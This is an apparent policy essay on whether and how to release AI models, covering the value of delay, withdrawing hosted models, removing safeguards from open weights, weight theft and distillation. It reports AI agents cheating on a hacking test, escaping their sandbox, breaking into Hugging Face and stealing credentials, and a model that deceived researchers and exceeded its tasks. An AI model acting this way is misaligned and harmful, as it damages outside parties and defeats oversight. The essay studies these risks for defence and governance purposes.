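Optimists are people who would adopt the technology on present knowledge, and pessimists are people who would not. When adoption is irreversible and people can learn more about the technology only by using it, both groups move towards a limited release. Suppose the developer in the example can release its model to a share x of users in the first period and can't take it back from them. Under Gans's assumptions, the total value is 2 + 9x − 7x². It peaks at 4.9, when the developer releases to about 64 percent of users, compared with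 4 for a full release and 2 for none. If the probability of danger is 14 percent, a full release loses 2.4 on average, but releasing to 44 percent of users gains about 0.7. A pessimist should therefore accept some irreversible exposure in order to learn.

This compromise is hard to apply to model weights. A developer can share them with a few partners and hope that none of them leaks the weights, but it can't publish them to only 64 percent of the world. If the danger could be discovered only by publishing the weights, the developer in the example should publish, because publishing is worth 4 and waiting without news is worth 2. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, which deals with genetically modified organisms, shows that the case for caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

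Fisher and Hanemann faced the same objection in 1985 and replied by asking whether people can learn only by going ahead and, if so, how far they have to go. Both questions apply equally well to AI. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, but a few exploratory wells may be enough. People can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without clearing any of it. Fisher and Hanemann thought cases like the forest were more common in environmental decisions, where the main uncertainty was usually about what development would destroy.

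AI has both kinds of uncertainty. A developer can measure in the lab how well a model finds security holes, but it is much harder to predict there how a chatbot will affect students' motivation over several years. Gans thinks lab results carry over well when the process being studied works the same way in real use, as with medicines and building materials, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. On this view, a developer can often investigate before release the dangers that most justify withholding weights, such as help with weapons. Slow social effects are harder to investigate, but most of them also arise with hosted models, which a provider can change or withdraw.

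A hosted trial lets a provider discover problems as people use the model, while keeping control of the weights. Gans's case for fast adoption is therefore a good argument for opening hosted access early, but a much weaker one for publishing weights early. Tewari (2026), a venture investor, reached a similar conclusion about companies that buy AI systems in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*. In Tewari's model, a limited pilot is better than waiting exactly when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari warns that advice to start small is incomplete unless the lessons carry over to full deployment.

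*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) presents a later model in which people also discover harms through use. It finds that holding firms liable for harm often works better than imposing restrictions beforehand, because liable firms take both known and possible harm into account. This advantage depends on courts being able to identify a responsible firm and make it pay, which is harder when someone else has altered the weights a firm published.

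### What a hosted trial may fail to show

A hosted trial with few incidents shows that the model and the provider's safeguards work acceptably together. It shows much less about how safe the model would be if its weights were published, because people who download them can remove those safeguards.

In the example, such a trial has a low r. If it reveals nothing about altered weights, running it and then publishing is worth 4, the same as publishing at once. Trusting the trial too much can leave the developer worse off. Suppose the weights have a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Publishing them would then lose 6 per period on average, so a developer with no further information should keep them private. A developer that mistakes a trial that finds no problems for proof of safety would publish them and bear that average loss.

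The developer can fill part of this gap by retraining a copy of the model for harmful tasks before publishing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. This lets the developer study in the lab the version that misusers would have. How reliable the test is depends on whether the developer tries as hard as later attackers, who may use techniques that do not exist yet. A trial and a test of this kind cover different dangers, so a good result from one does not make the other unnecessary.

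Waiting helps only if the information arrives before the developer decides. If serious misuse usually takes a year to develop, a two-week trial will probably miss it, and extending the trial to four weeks won't help much. A developer that delays a release should be able to say what it expects to learn, by when, and which results would lead it to withhold the weights.

### Losses on both sides

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. A model might help researchers find a treatment sooner, or help a hospital repair its software before criminals break in. A better decision later can't help people who die during the delay. In the two-period example, waiting for the truth is worth 9 and publishing now is worth 4, so publishing now is better if the delay causes additional losses of more than 5. Hosted access can prevent many of these losses, though not for people who need the weights themselves.

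The OECD chapter describes a similar conflict in climate policy. Some people argue for delaying emissions controls because the money spent on them can't be recovered and the science is improving. But emissions continue during the delay, and the warming they cause may also be irreversible. The decision depends on the size and probability of both losses.

A developer's losses from waiting should be considered separately from society's. Pindyck notes that a firm may have to invest quickly to keep a competitor out. The firm loses if it waits, but society may lose little if users get a similar product from someone else. The availability of similar models also affects how much harm a delay can prevent.

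The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known critique of precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under strong versions of the precautionary principle, governments should act against a possible harm even without proof that it will occur. Sunstein argues that such a rule gives no guidance, because every course of action carries some risk. Strict drug testing keeps dangerous medicines off the market but also delays medicines that would save lives, so the principle seems to forbid both strict and lax testing. In Sunstein's view, people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to worry about vivid or unfamiliar dangers and think less about benefits they never receive.

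This is a strong objection to the rule that a developer must never publish weights that might be dangerous. Quasi-option value avoids much of it, because the calculation weighs the losses from delay against the losses from release and counts waiting as a benefit only if useful information is likely to arrive. Sunstein accepts a version of the argument in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), which treats the losses from precaution as something accepted in order to keep an option open. The article also warns that irreversibility alone proves little, because every death is irreversible and so is spending on a regulation that turns out to be unnecessary.

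The biases Sunstein describes can still affect how people estimate the probabilities. In the example, the case for waiting depends on whether the risk is above 6.7 percent, and nobody can estimate the risk from a new AI model that precisely. Someone who finds bioweapons easier to imagine than a delayed cure may choose 10 percent, while someone who finds the delayed cure easier to imagine may choose 2 percent. The OECD chapter points out that waiting can still be useful when the probabilities are unknown, because it may help people estimate them.

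The mathematical result holds more widely than economists had recognised, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a study of when the prospect of learning should make people more cautious. But it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD chapter cites a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest than if the values had been known, but that uncertainty mattered considerably less than counting the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The equivalent question for AI is how much harm the release could do to people outside the transaction. In the two-period example, reducing the loss from 70 to 20 makes immediate release worth 14, compared with 9 for waiting, even though the release is still just as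 irreversible.

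## Which harms remain after a hosted model is fixed or switched off?

Fixing or switching off a hosted model prevents further harm from it, but can't undo a death, take back a secret that someone has already copied, or close a security hole in another company's software. How much harm is left to prevent depends on how soon someone notices the problem.

### A withdrawal that reached everyone

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. It also gave a few trusted security partners Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals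 from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and the company moved that day to disable both models for all customers.

A host can block particular users only if it can identify them. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

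While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and the company restored access the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it.

The withdrawal stopped every customer from using the old version while Anthropic worked on the fix, whereas people who hold published weights could have kept using it. But hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. The 99 percent figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic expects people to find others.

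The case is a weak test of what withdrawing a model can achieve after serious misuse, because there was probably little harm to contain. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Fable 5 had instead shown a criminal a dangerous and unknown flaw on 10 June, disabling the model on 12 June would neither have erased the criminal's knowledge nor repaired the flaw.

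OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in September, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. Because OpenAI had not released the model, it had no customers to cut off. But cancelling a release protects outsiders only if the model cannot reach them during testing, and two months earlier other OpenAI models had reached outsiders during testing.

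### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. They worked as agents, carrying out tasks by running programs and commands. To succeed, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer.

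OpenAI ran the test on isolated virtual computers, known as sandboxes, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also tested, without the commercial version's safeguards.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for solutions elsewhere. They communicated through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that OpenAI had connected to the sandboxes so agents could install what they needed. The table combines that account with OpenAI's longer technical report.

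| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file | None |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the store | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet at about this time |
| 26–27 June | They gained administrator access to the store | Staff traced an alert to the test but decided not to stop it |
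| 4–7 July | Their heavy use made the store crash | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its security tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | They set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | None |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off network access |
| 13–19 July | They broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the test |

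The people in charge of the response in early July did not understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, but did not change the research model. That model had trained while the first message board was in use, and agents running on it soon found another way to leave notes.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, agents used some of them, along with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on 41 of its production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for cloud services and the company's messaging platform, according to OpenAI's technical report. They copied some private data onto public pages.

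Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses AI to sort security alerts detected it. In the timeline given by noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible.

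OpenAI did not at first know that it had a role in the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, after an alert on its own systems, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of its role because Hugging Face had already revoked credentials on that list after the attack.

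Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. So even a developer that has never shared a model may need several days to find every copy.

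Switching off the research model earlier would not have removed what its agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code from the earlier break-ins in a part of the store that anyone on the system could read. They used these to regain administrator access.

### Harm can begin before release

The intrusion harmed an outside company even though OpenAI had not released the main model and had no plans to. The safeguards that protect customers were not in place. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. A model may therefore be more dangerous during testing than after release, even though far fewer people can use it during testing.

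Other companies have had experiences like OpenAI's. MacRumors (2026) reported that Anthropic had found similar behaviour by Claude, and that a Meta model had hacked another company during a security evaluation.

These cases complicate the advice to test more before release. Developers need to test models without safeguards to learn what someone who removed them could do, but such a test exposes outsiders to the same abilities if the sandbox fails. Delaying release does not reduce this risk if the developer keeps testing with the same weak containment.

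In August, OpenAI paused part of its work on its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI later rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its label for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company's rules require stronger safeguards for a model with that rating, during development as well as before release.

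### What each kind of harm needs

Harms that remain after a fix differ in who can still limit them and what is permanently lost. The table also separates harm the July intrusion caused from harm it did not.

| Harm | How people can limit it afterwards | What they cannot restore | Part of the July intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | Treat survivors and compensate families | The lives, and sometimes the survivors' health | No |
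| Stolen passwords and keys | Replace them | Whatever the thief took while they worked | Yes |
| Disclosed private data | Remove public copies and warn the people affected | Secrecy | Yes |
| Knowledge of a software flaw | Fix every exposed system | The time when attackers did not know of it | Yes |
| A pathogen set loose | Isolate and treat patients, vaccinate others | The lives and health already lost | No |

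**Death and injury.** Some injuries heal, and money can cover the costs of others, but death is permanent, and a model could cause one indirectly. If agents disabled a hospital's computers, staff might restore every file from backups within a day, but a patient whose treatment they had to postpone could still die. This example is hypothetical, and the documented damage in July was to computers and data.

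**Secrets and personal data.** Changing a stolen password makes the thief's copy useless, but a stolen medical record or private message stays informative, and the person it describes can't replace it. Hugging Face could rotate its credentials, but neither company could undo the fact that the four private code repositories had been read.

Removing private data from a public page is still worthwhile because it stops later visitors from copying it, but earlier visitors may already have copied it. In one case, agents encrypted a private archive of test material before uploading it to a public page in five parts, which reduced the chance that strangers could read it. Other agents uploaded rows from private datasets. When test answers may have leaked, a developer can no longer be sure that a model's good score reflects ability.

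Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. Its 16 July disclosure left open whether the agents had reached customers' data.

**Knowledge of a software flaw.** When an AI model finds a software flaw and someone learns of it, switching off the model doesn't remove the flaw. The affected systems have to be repaired, which is harder when more people run the software. Hugging Face could close the flaws in its own service by itself. The flaws in Artifactory needed a patch from its developer, JFrog, and every organisation that runs its own copy has to install it.

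The agents also exploited a publicly known flaw. On 19 July, they noticed a machine running a version of Linux with a recently disclosed vulnerability, downloaded code that exploited it, adapted the code to the machine and took full control. Restricting OpenAI's models would not have made that code secret again. The machine would have been safe from this attack only if someone had updated it first.

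Defenders were slower than the agents at several points in July. OpenAI spent 5 and 6 July closing the routes that agents had used to take over the store. It restarted its security tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents got back onto the internet through another flaw. At Hugging Face, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to controlling parts of several clusters (groups of linked computers). They began on a Saturday, and the security team cut them off about two days later.

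AI also speeds up the defenders' work. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, although it had to switch to an open-weight model when hosted models refused to process the attack data. Its staff learned from the analysis what to repair, but they still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, which analysis alone does not speed up.

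Switching off a model does not stop a virus it helped design from spreading between people, though doing so might stop someone from making a second one. Public health services can still save many lives by isolating and treating patients and developing vaccines, so the total harm is not fixed when the virus is released.

An outbreak caused with the help of AI is still a projected harm. Axios mentions that Stanford researchers used AI to create a synthetic virus, which is evidence of what AI can help experts make. An attacker would also have to produce a dangerous virus and release it. The reason to prepare is that an outbreak could be severe and a developer could do little about it afterwards.

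In July, agents took two actions that could have spread damage to other systems but apparently did not. They replaced a trusted software image, a packaged copy of a program, with one they controlled, but OpenAI found no sign that any other system had run it. They also changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed adding the change to the main code, but it never went into use. These actions are evidence of what the agents could reach and should not count as actual harm.

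### Why the delay before detection matters

A fast patch prevents only the harm that would have come after it. Suppose a fault does the same amount of harm every day, goes unnoticed for 20 days and takes another day to fix. Cutting the repair time to an hour would reduce the total harm by less than 5 percent, while noticing the fault after 10 days would reduce it by almost half.

Delay matters more when the harm is growing. If cases of an infection double every three days, a week's delay means about five times as many. Data theft may be complete within minutes, so even same-day detection can come too late to protect anything except passwords, which can still be changed.

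The agents first accessed the internet without authorisation on 26 May, 54 days before the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to stop the test. If staff had stopped it for good after an earlier alert on 27 June, it would have ended two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face came six days before the 19 July alert, so stopping the test mainly protected OpenAI's own systems.

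Better monitoring could have shortened the delay. OpenAI has systems that automatically read its models' written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, but it was not running them on this test. It estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. They may do less well in future incidents, because OpenAI improved them knowing what had happened in this one, and the next may look different.

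Staff also have to act on alerts. In June, they received a warning, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but the lost research time is usually a small loss when agents can take over several clusters in half a day.

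Even a thorough investigation can miss part of what happened. In September, International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, had found evidence of earlier activity. OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts as early as 13 May and sent unusual files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for ways in. The researchers who reviewed the activity found no evidence that it led to a breach. OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used a Hugging Face credential in May, but the probing became public only four months after it happened. Until someone finds such activity, nobody can tell the account holders or check what else the agents reached.

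## What can still be done once model weights are public, leaked or stolen?

Once weights have left a developer's control, people can still make the model harder to find, replace it for most of its users and pressure companies that run it. They can't take it away from someone who has a copy and wants to keep it. Protection against that person depends mostly on which abilities the developer had already kept out of the weights and how well it had guarded the files.

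### Remedies that reach some of the copies

The quickest step is to stop offering the file. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, halting downloads can slow a model's spread. This probably helps most in the first days, while few people have a copy. But the developer controls only its own page, and others may have uploaded renamed or altered copies. Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. New models arrive constantly, and a site would often have to try altering a model to learn what others could make it do, which is too expensive to repeat for thousands of models.

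A licence can forbid harmful uses and let the developer sue, but it mostly restrains identifiable companies with something to lose. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets the company end the agreement with a user who breaks its terms, and that user must then delete the model. This comes close to a recall only if Meta can find out who broke the terms, and it receives no records from someone who runs the model at home. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an irrevocable right to copy and alter the files, so it has no general right to demand deletion even from users it can identify.

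A corrected version can reach many more people, and the UK AI Security Institute suggests that it can make a withdrawn model obsolete sooner. But it replaces the old file only where users choose to install it. A company that has adapted the old version to its own data may have to repeat that work and test its product again. Models built from the old version also keep the fault until their developers rebuild them from the new one.

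Suppose a million people have copies of a model, and a thousand of them want it for a dangerous ability. If 95 percent of the others install a corrected version, about 51,000 old copies stay in use. If the fault is a bug that gives users wrong answers, the harm falls by roughly 95 percent. If the fault is the dangerous ability, the harm may not fall at all, because the thousand who want it still have the old version. The developer sees the same download figures in both cases. The thousand might also switch if the new version were much better in general, but that would help only if it were harder to use for the same purpose.

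Tracing means working out which model an altered copy came from. It can show the sites that distribute models which copies to remove, but the sites still have to remove them. Casper and colleagues describe marks that developers can hide in the weights, statistical tests of whether two models have a common origin, and methods that reconstruct a family tree from the weights alone. A developer that gives each early recipient a differently marked copy may learn who leaked the model. Marks that depend on the software that chooses a model's words are weak because whoever runs the model can change that software. The UK AI Security Institute compares tracing to fingerprinting because people can evade it with some effort, but it is still useful. The institute thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution sites to adopt tracing.

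Pressure on companies that run open-weight models for others can bring a correction to more users. Such a company has the same controls as the developer of a hosted model, so it can correct the model for its customers if it agrees to. Persuading a few dozen companies is easier than persuading a million individuals. The correction won't reach people who run the model on their own machines, or who rent computing power without telling the owner what they run on it. A company in another country may also refuse.

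### How cheaply safeguards come off

Some developers publish a separate filter with the weights. Anyone running the model can leave the filter out, so it mainly prevents accidents and helps businesses that want a safer product. Developers build other safeguards into the weights, usually by training the model to refuse harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people need only minutes and a few dozen training examples to undo even the safeguards designed to resist tampering.

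Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to alter one themselves. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by the policy researchers Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, notes that Hugging Face carries thousands of versions of advanced models without their safeguards, including hundreds derived from OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, so some of the harm has already happened.

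*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the safeguards of 21 open-weight models survive nine kinds of tampering. The models had up to about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. The researchers searched for the most damaging settings for each kind of tampering and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing.

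All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the worst attack. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter. Retraining for a harmless purpose, such as adapting a model to a company's field, also weakened the safeguards.

The limit on lost ability matters because tampering can ruin a model. Without the limit, one model complied with harmful requests, but its score on the general test fell from 59 to 18 percent, so it was probably little use to anyone making them. A high compliance score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous even when its abilities survive, since a small model may answer every question but know nothing that would help an attacker. This suggests leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model as another safeguard.

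### What "Deep Ignorance" removed

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether a model trained without text on a dangerous subject still lacks that knowledge after someone tries to add it through further training. The subject was biology that might help someone make a weapon. As a harmless substitute for that knowledge, the researchers measured how well the model answered public exam questions about related science.

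The filter had two stages. The first searched each training document for terms from a list that another AI model had drawn up from 24,453 biology papers. About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier sorted the rest by whether they were about the unwanted subject. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

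The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They trained one on unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. This discarded many harmless documents, but they preferred that to missing dangerous ones.

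The researchers also had to make sure that the exam measured knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of unrelated abilities (common sense, reading and general knowledge), they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

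The researchers attacked the models by retraining them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. They still lacked the filtered knowledge after retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid one of the added safeguards.

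The ten thousand steps of retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. The attack text contained roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training data. A determined group could afford to retrain for much longer. Its main difficulty might be finding enough suitable text, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is a serious obstacle.

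### When someone supplies the missing knowledge

Filtering removes knowledge from a model but leaves its ability to understand what it reads. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts to answer unaided but easy with a summary of the relevant paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summaries. Someone can therefore restore some of the filtered knowledge by connecting such a model to a search engine or a folder of papers.

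The researchers combined filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. This stopped the models from using the summaries, but no model withstood retraining and summaries together.

Researchers disagree about how much this failure matters. *Deep Ignorance* argues that a person who can find the right paper can simply read it, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for technical answers better than novices, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would be little help even with a search engine. They knew of no test of this in large models. The experiment also gave each model a passage that contained the answer, whereas a real attacker would have to find many passages and work out how they fit together.

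It is also unclear how widely filtering training data would work. The *Deep Ignorance* models were much smaller than the leading open-weight models, and a larger model may learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses. According to Casper and colleagues, one attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss was ineffective, though developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to say why. Filtering seems to work best for removing knowledge of whole fields of science, and poorly for removing general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Hacking is particularly difficult because a model needs much of the same knowledge to find a security hole as to fix it.

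### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Developers would often prefer to fix an existing model, since filtering the training data means training again from the start. Unlearning methods try to erase or suppress knowledge in a trained model. Tamper-resistant training usually simulates hostile changes to the model and adjusts the weights to make those changes less effective.

Both approaches have struggled under outside testing. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of such methods often report that they withstand training on thousands of examples or more, but independent testers have broken the best methods within several hundred training steps. This is probably because training after the fact changes a model's behavior more than its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that further training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities,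 which remain and can be revived quickly.

Hossain and colleagues' results for one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, show how little some defences gain and how much others cost:

| Version | Harmfulness score after the worst attack | General test score before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | About 45% |
| CRL, which extends circuit breaking | 0.87 | About 45% |
| TAR, which trains against simulated tampering | 0.76 | About 18% |

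TAR lowers the harmfulness score a little but makes the model much worse at ordinary tasks. About 8 points of the drop in task performance came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Some defences did better against a deliberately weak attack. After careful tuning, one of them, Booster, reduced another model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Neither of the two defences tuned this way kept the score below 0.82 against a full-strength attack. Such defences may protect a company that weakens a model's safeguards by accident, but they won't stop someone who keeps trying.

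Later research from 2026 supports this conclusion. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines TAR and a similar method, SEAM. The designers of both methods assumed that an attacker would have to retrain the model, but some known attacks need no retraining, and earlier studies had not tried them on these defences. In November, Tse and colleagues still found that available safeguards typically fail across the full range of changes that a holder can make.

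Filtering looks stronger than either alternative, but researchers have not compared them all on equal terms. *TamperBench* measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, while *Deep Ignorance* measures its knowledge. Stephen Casper of MIT co-wrote both papers and the review of open problems, so their agreement does not come from three independent groups. The *Deep Ignorance* models are public, so others can attack them. Outside testers have found weaknesses in earlier defences, and the 10,000-step figure could well fall too.

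### Leaks and theft

A developer can lose control of weights it meant to restrict. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Meta checked who received the weights but could not control what each recipient did with them. About a week after the announcement, someone posted them on the forum 4chan for download through BitTorrent. Meta sent takedown requests, but people had already copied the files, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

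A thief has to get a very large file out of a data centre without anyone stopping the transfer. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied how compression makes this easier. If the weights take up a terabyte and the thief can send out one megabyte per second without attracting attention, the transfer takes almost 12 days. Compressing the file to a tenth of its size cuts this to 28 hours, which leaves the security team far less time to notice. Even the slower transfer might succeed, since OpenAI's agents had unauthorised internet access on and off for 54 days in 2026 before staff stopped their test.

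Thefts of model weights are hard to count, because a company may not notice one or may not want to announce it. In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, studied what it would take to protect weights from different kinds of attackers. It concluded that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would require large investments, starting immediately.

Even a small chance of theft increases the pre-release care a hosted model needs. In the earlier calculation, a fault in a hosted model caused $5 million of harm before the developer fixed it, while the same fault in published weights caused $600 million. If there is a 2 percent chance that someone steals the hosted model's weights, and stolen weights do as much harm as published ones, the expected loss from a fault rises from $5 million to about $17 million. The best level of care then rises from 0.69 units to about 1.9. The harm might be smaller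 if the thief keeps the weights private, or larger if the thief is a hostile government.

Security is therefore, like testing, a precaution to take before release. Unlike testing, it also limits the damage from faults that nobody has found yet. But it must be in place before the weights are leaked or stolen, because stronger security has no effect on a copy that is already out. A model needs protection as soon as it exists. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but if it kept the weights, someone could still steal them.

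### Copying a hosted model through its answers

Distillation can also spread a hosted model's abilities to competitors who don't have its weights. A competitor sends the model many requests, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. US companies forbid this, but they can't always tell who their customers are.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By September, Anthropic had described campaigns by seven Chinese labs in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba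 alone.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. These accounts come from one side of a commercial and political dispute, although Anthropic has direct records of the traffic it counted. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much ability the other models gained.

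Distillation means that a developer can't fully recall even a hosted model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer in June, but it couldn't erase answers that people had already saved. Companies that never used the model may have some of those answers. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought records of conversations with Claude from resellers who had kept them. A model trained on such records is different from the original and often weaker, and the original developer can't patch it or switch it off.

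A distilled model, which is trained on another model's saved answers, doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own experiments that such a model could help people towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the saved answers contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Blocking dangerous answers is therefore not enough to stop the underlying ability from spreading.

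Z.AI's GLM-5.3 shows how distillation could bring a closed model's abilities into open weights. Before its release, according to Anthropic, Z.AI tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because of the model's safeguards. It then turned to another US company's leading model, and used an older Claude model mainly to grade the answers, because it judged that both were less protected. Z.AI published the GLM-5.3 weights in August, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the model's improvement at hacking came from distillation. If a developer protects its newest model but leaves a slightly older one easy to copy, it protects only the abilities that the older model lacks.

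Providers can make this kind of copying harder. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and asks holders of suspicious accounts to prove their identity. The US agencies also advise companies to subtly change the answers they give suspected copiers, which could worsen service for honest customers mistaken for copiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that newer methods have cut the amount of data copiers take by about 90 to 99 percent.

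Even a 90 percent cut in Alibaba's campaign would leave about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic had found from all three companies in February. Anthropic's research also suggests that significant gains are possible with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Limiting who can use a model may protect it better. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

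### Old weights can become more capable

Downloaded weights stay the same unless someone alters them, but people may become able to do more with them over time. Casper and colleagues warn of "capability overhangs", abilities that a model could show but that standard tests don't bring out. They cite research in which a little extra training and longer reasoning raised a model's performance well above the advertised level.

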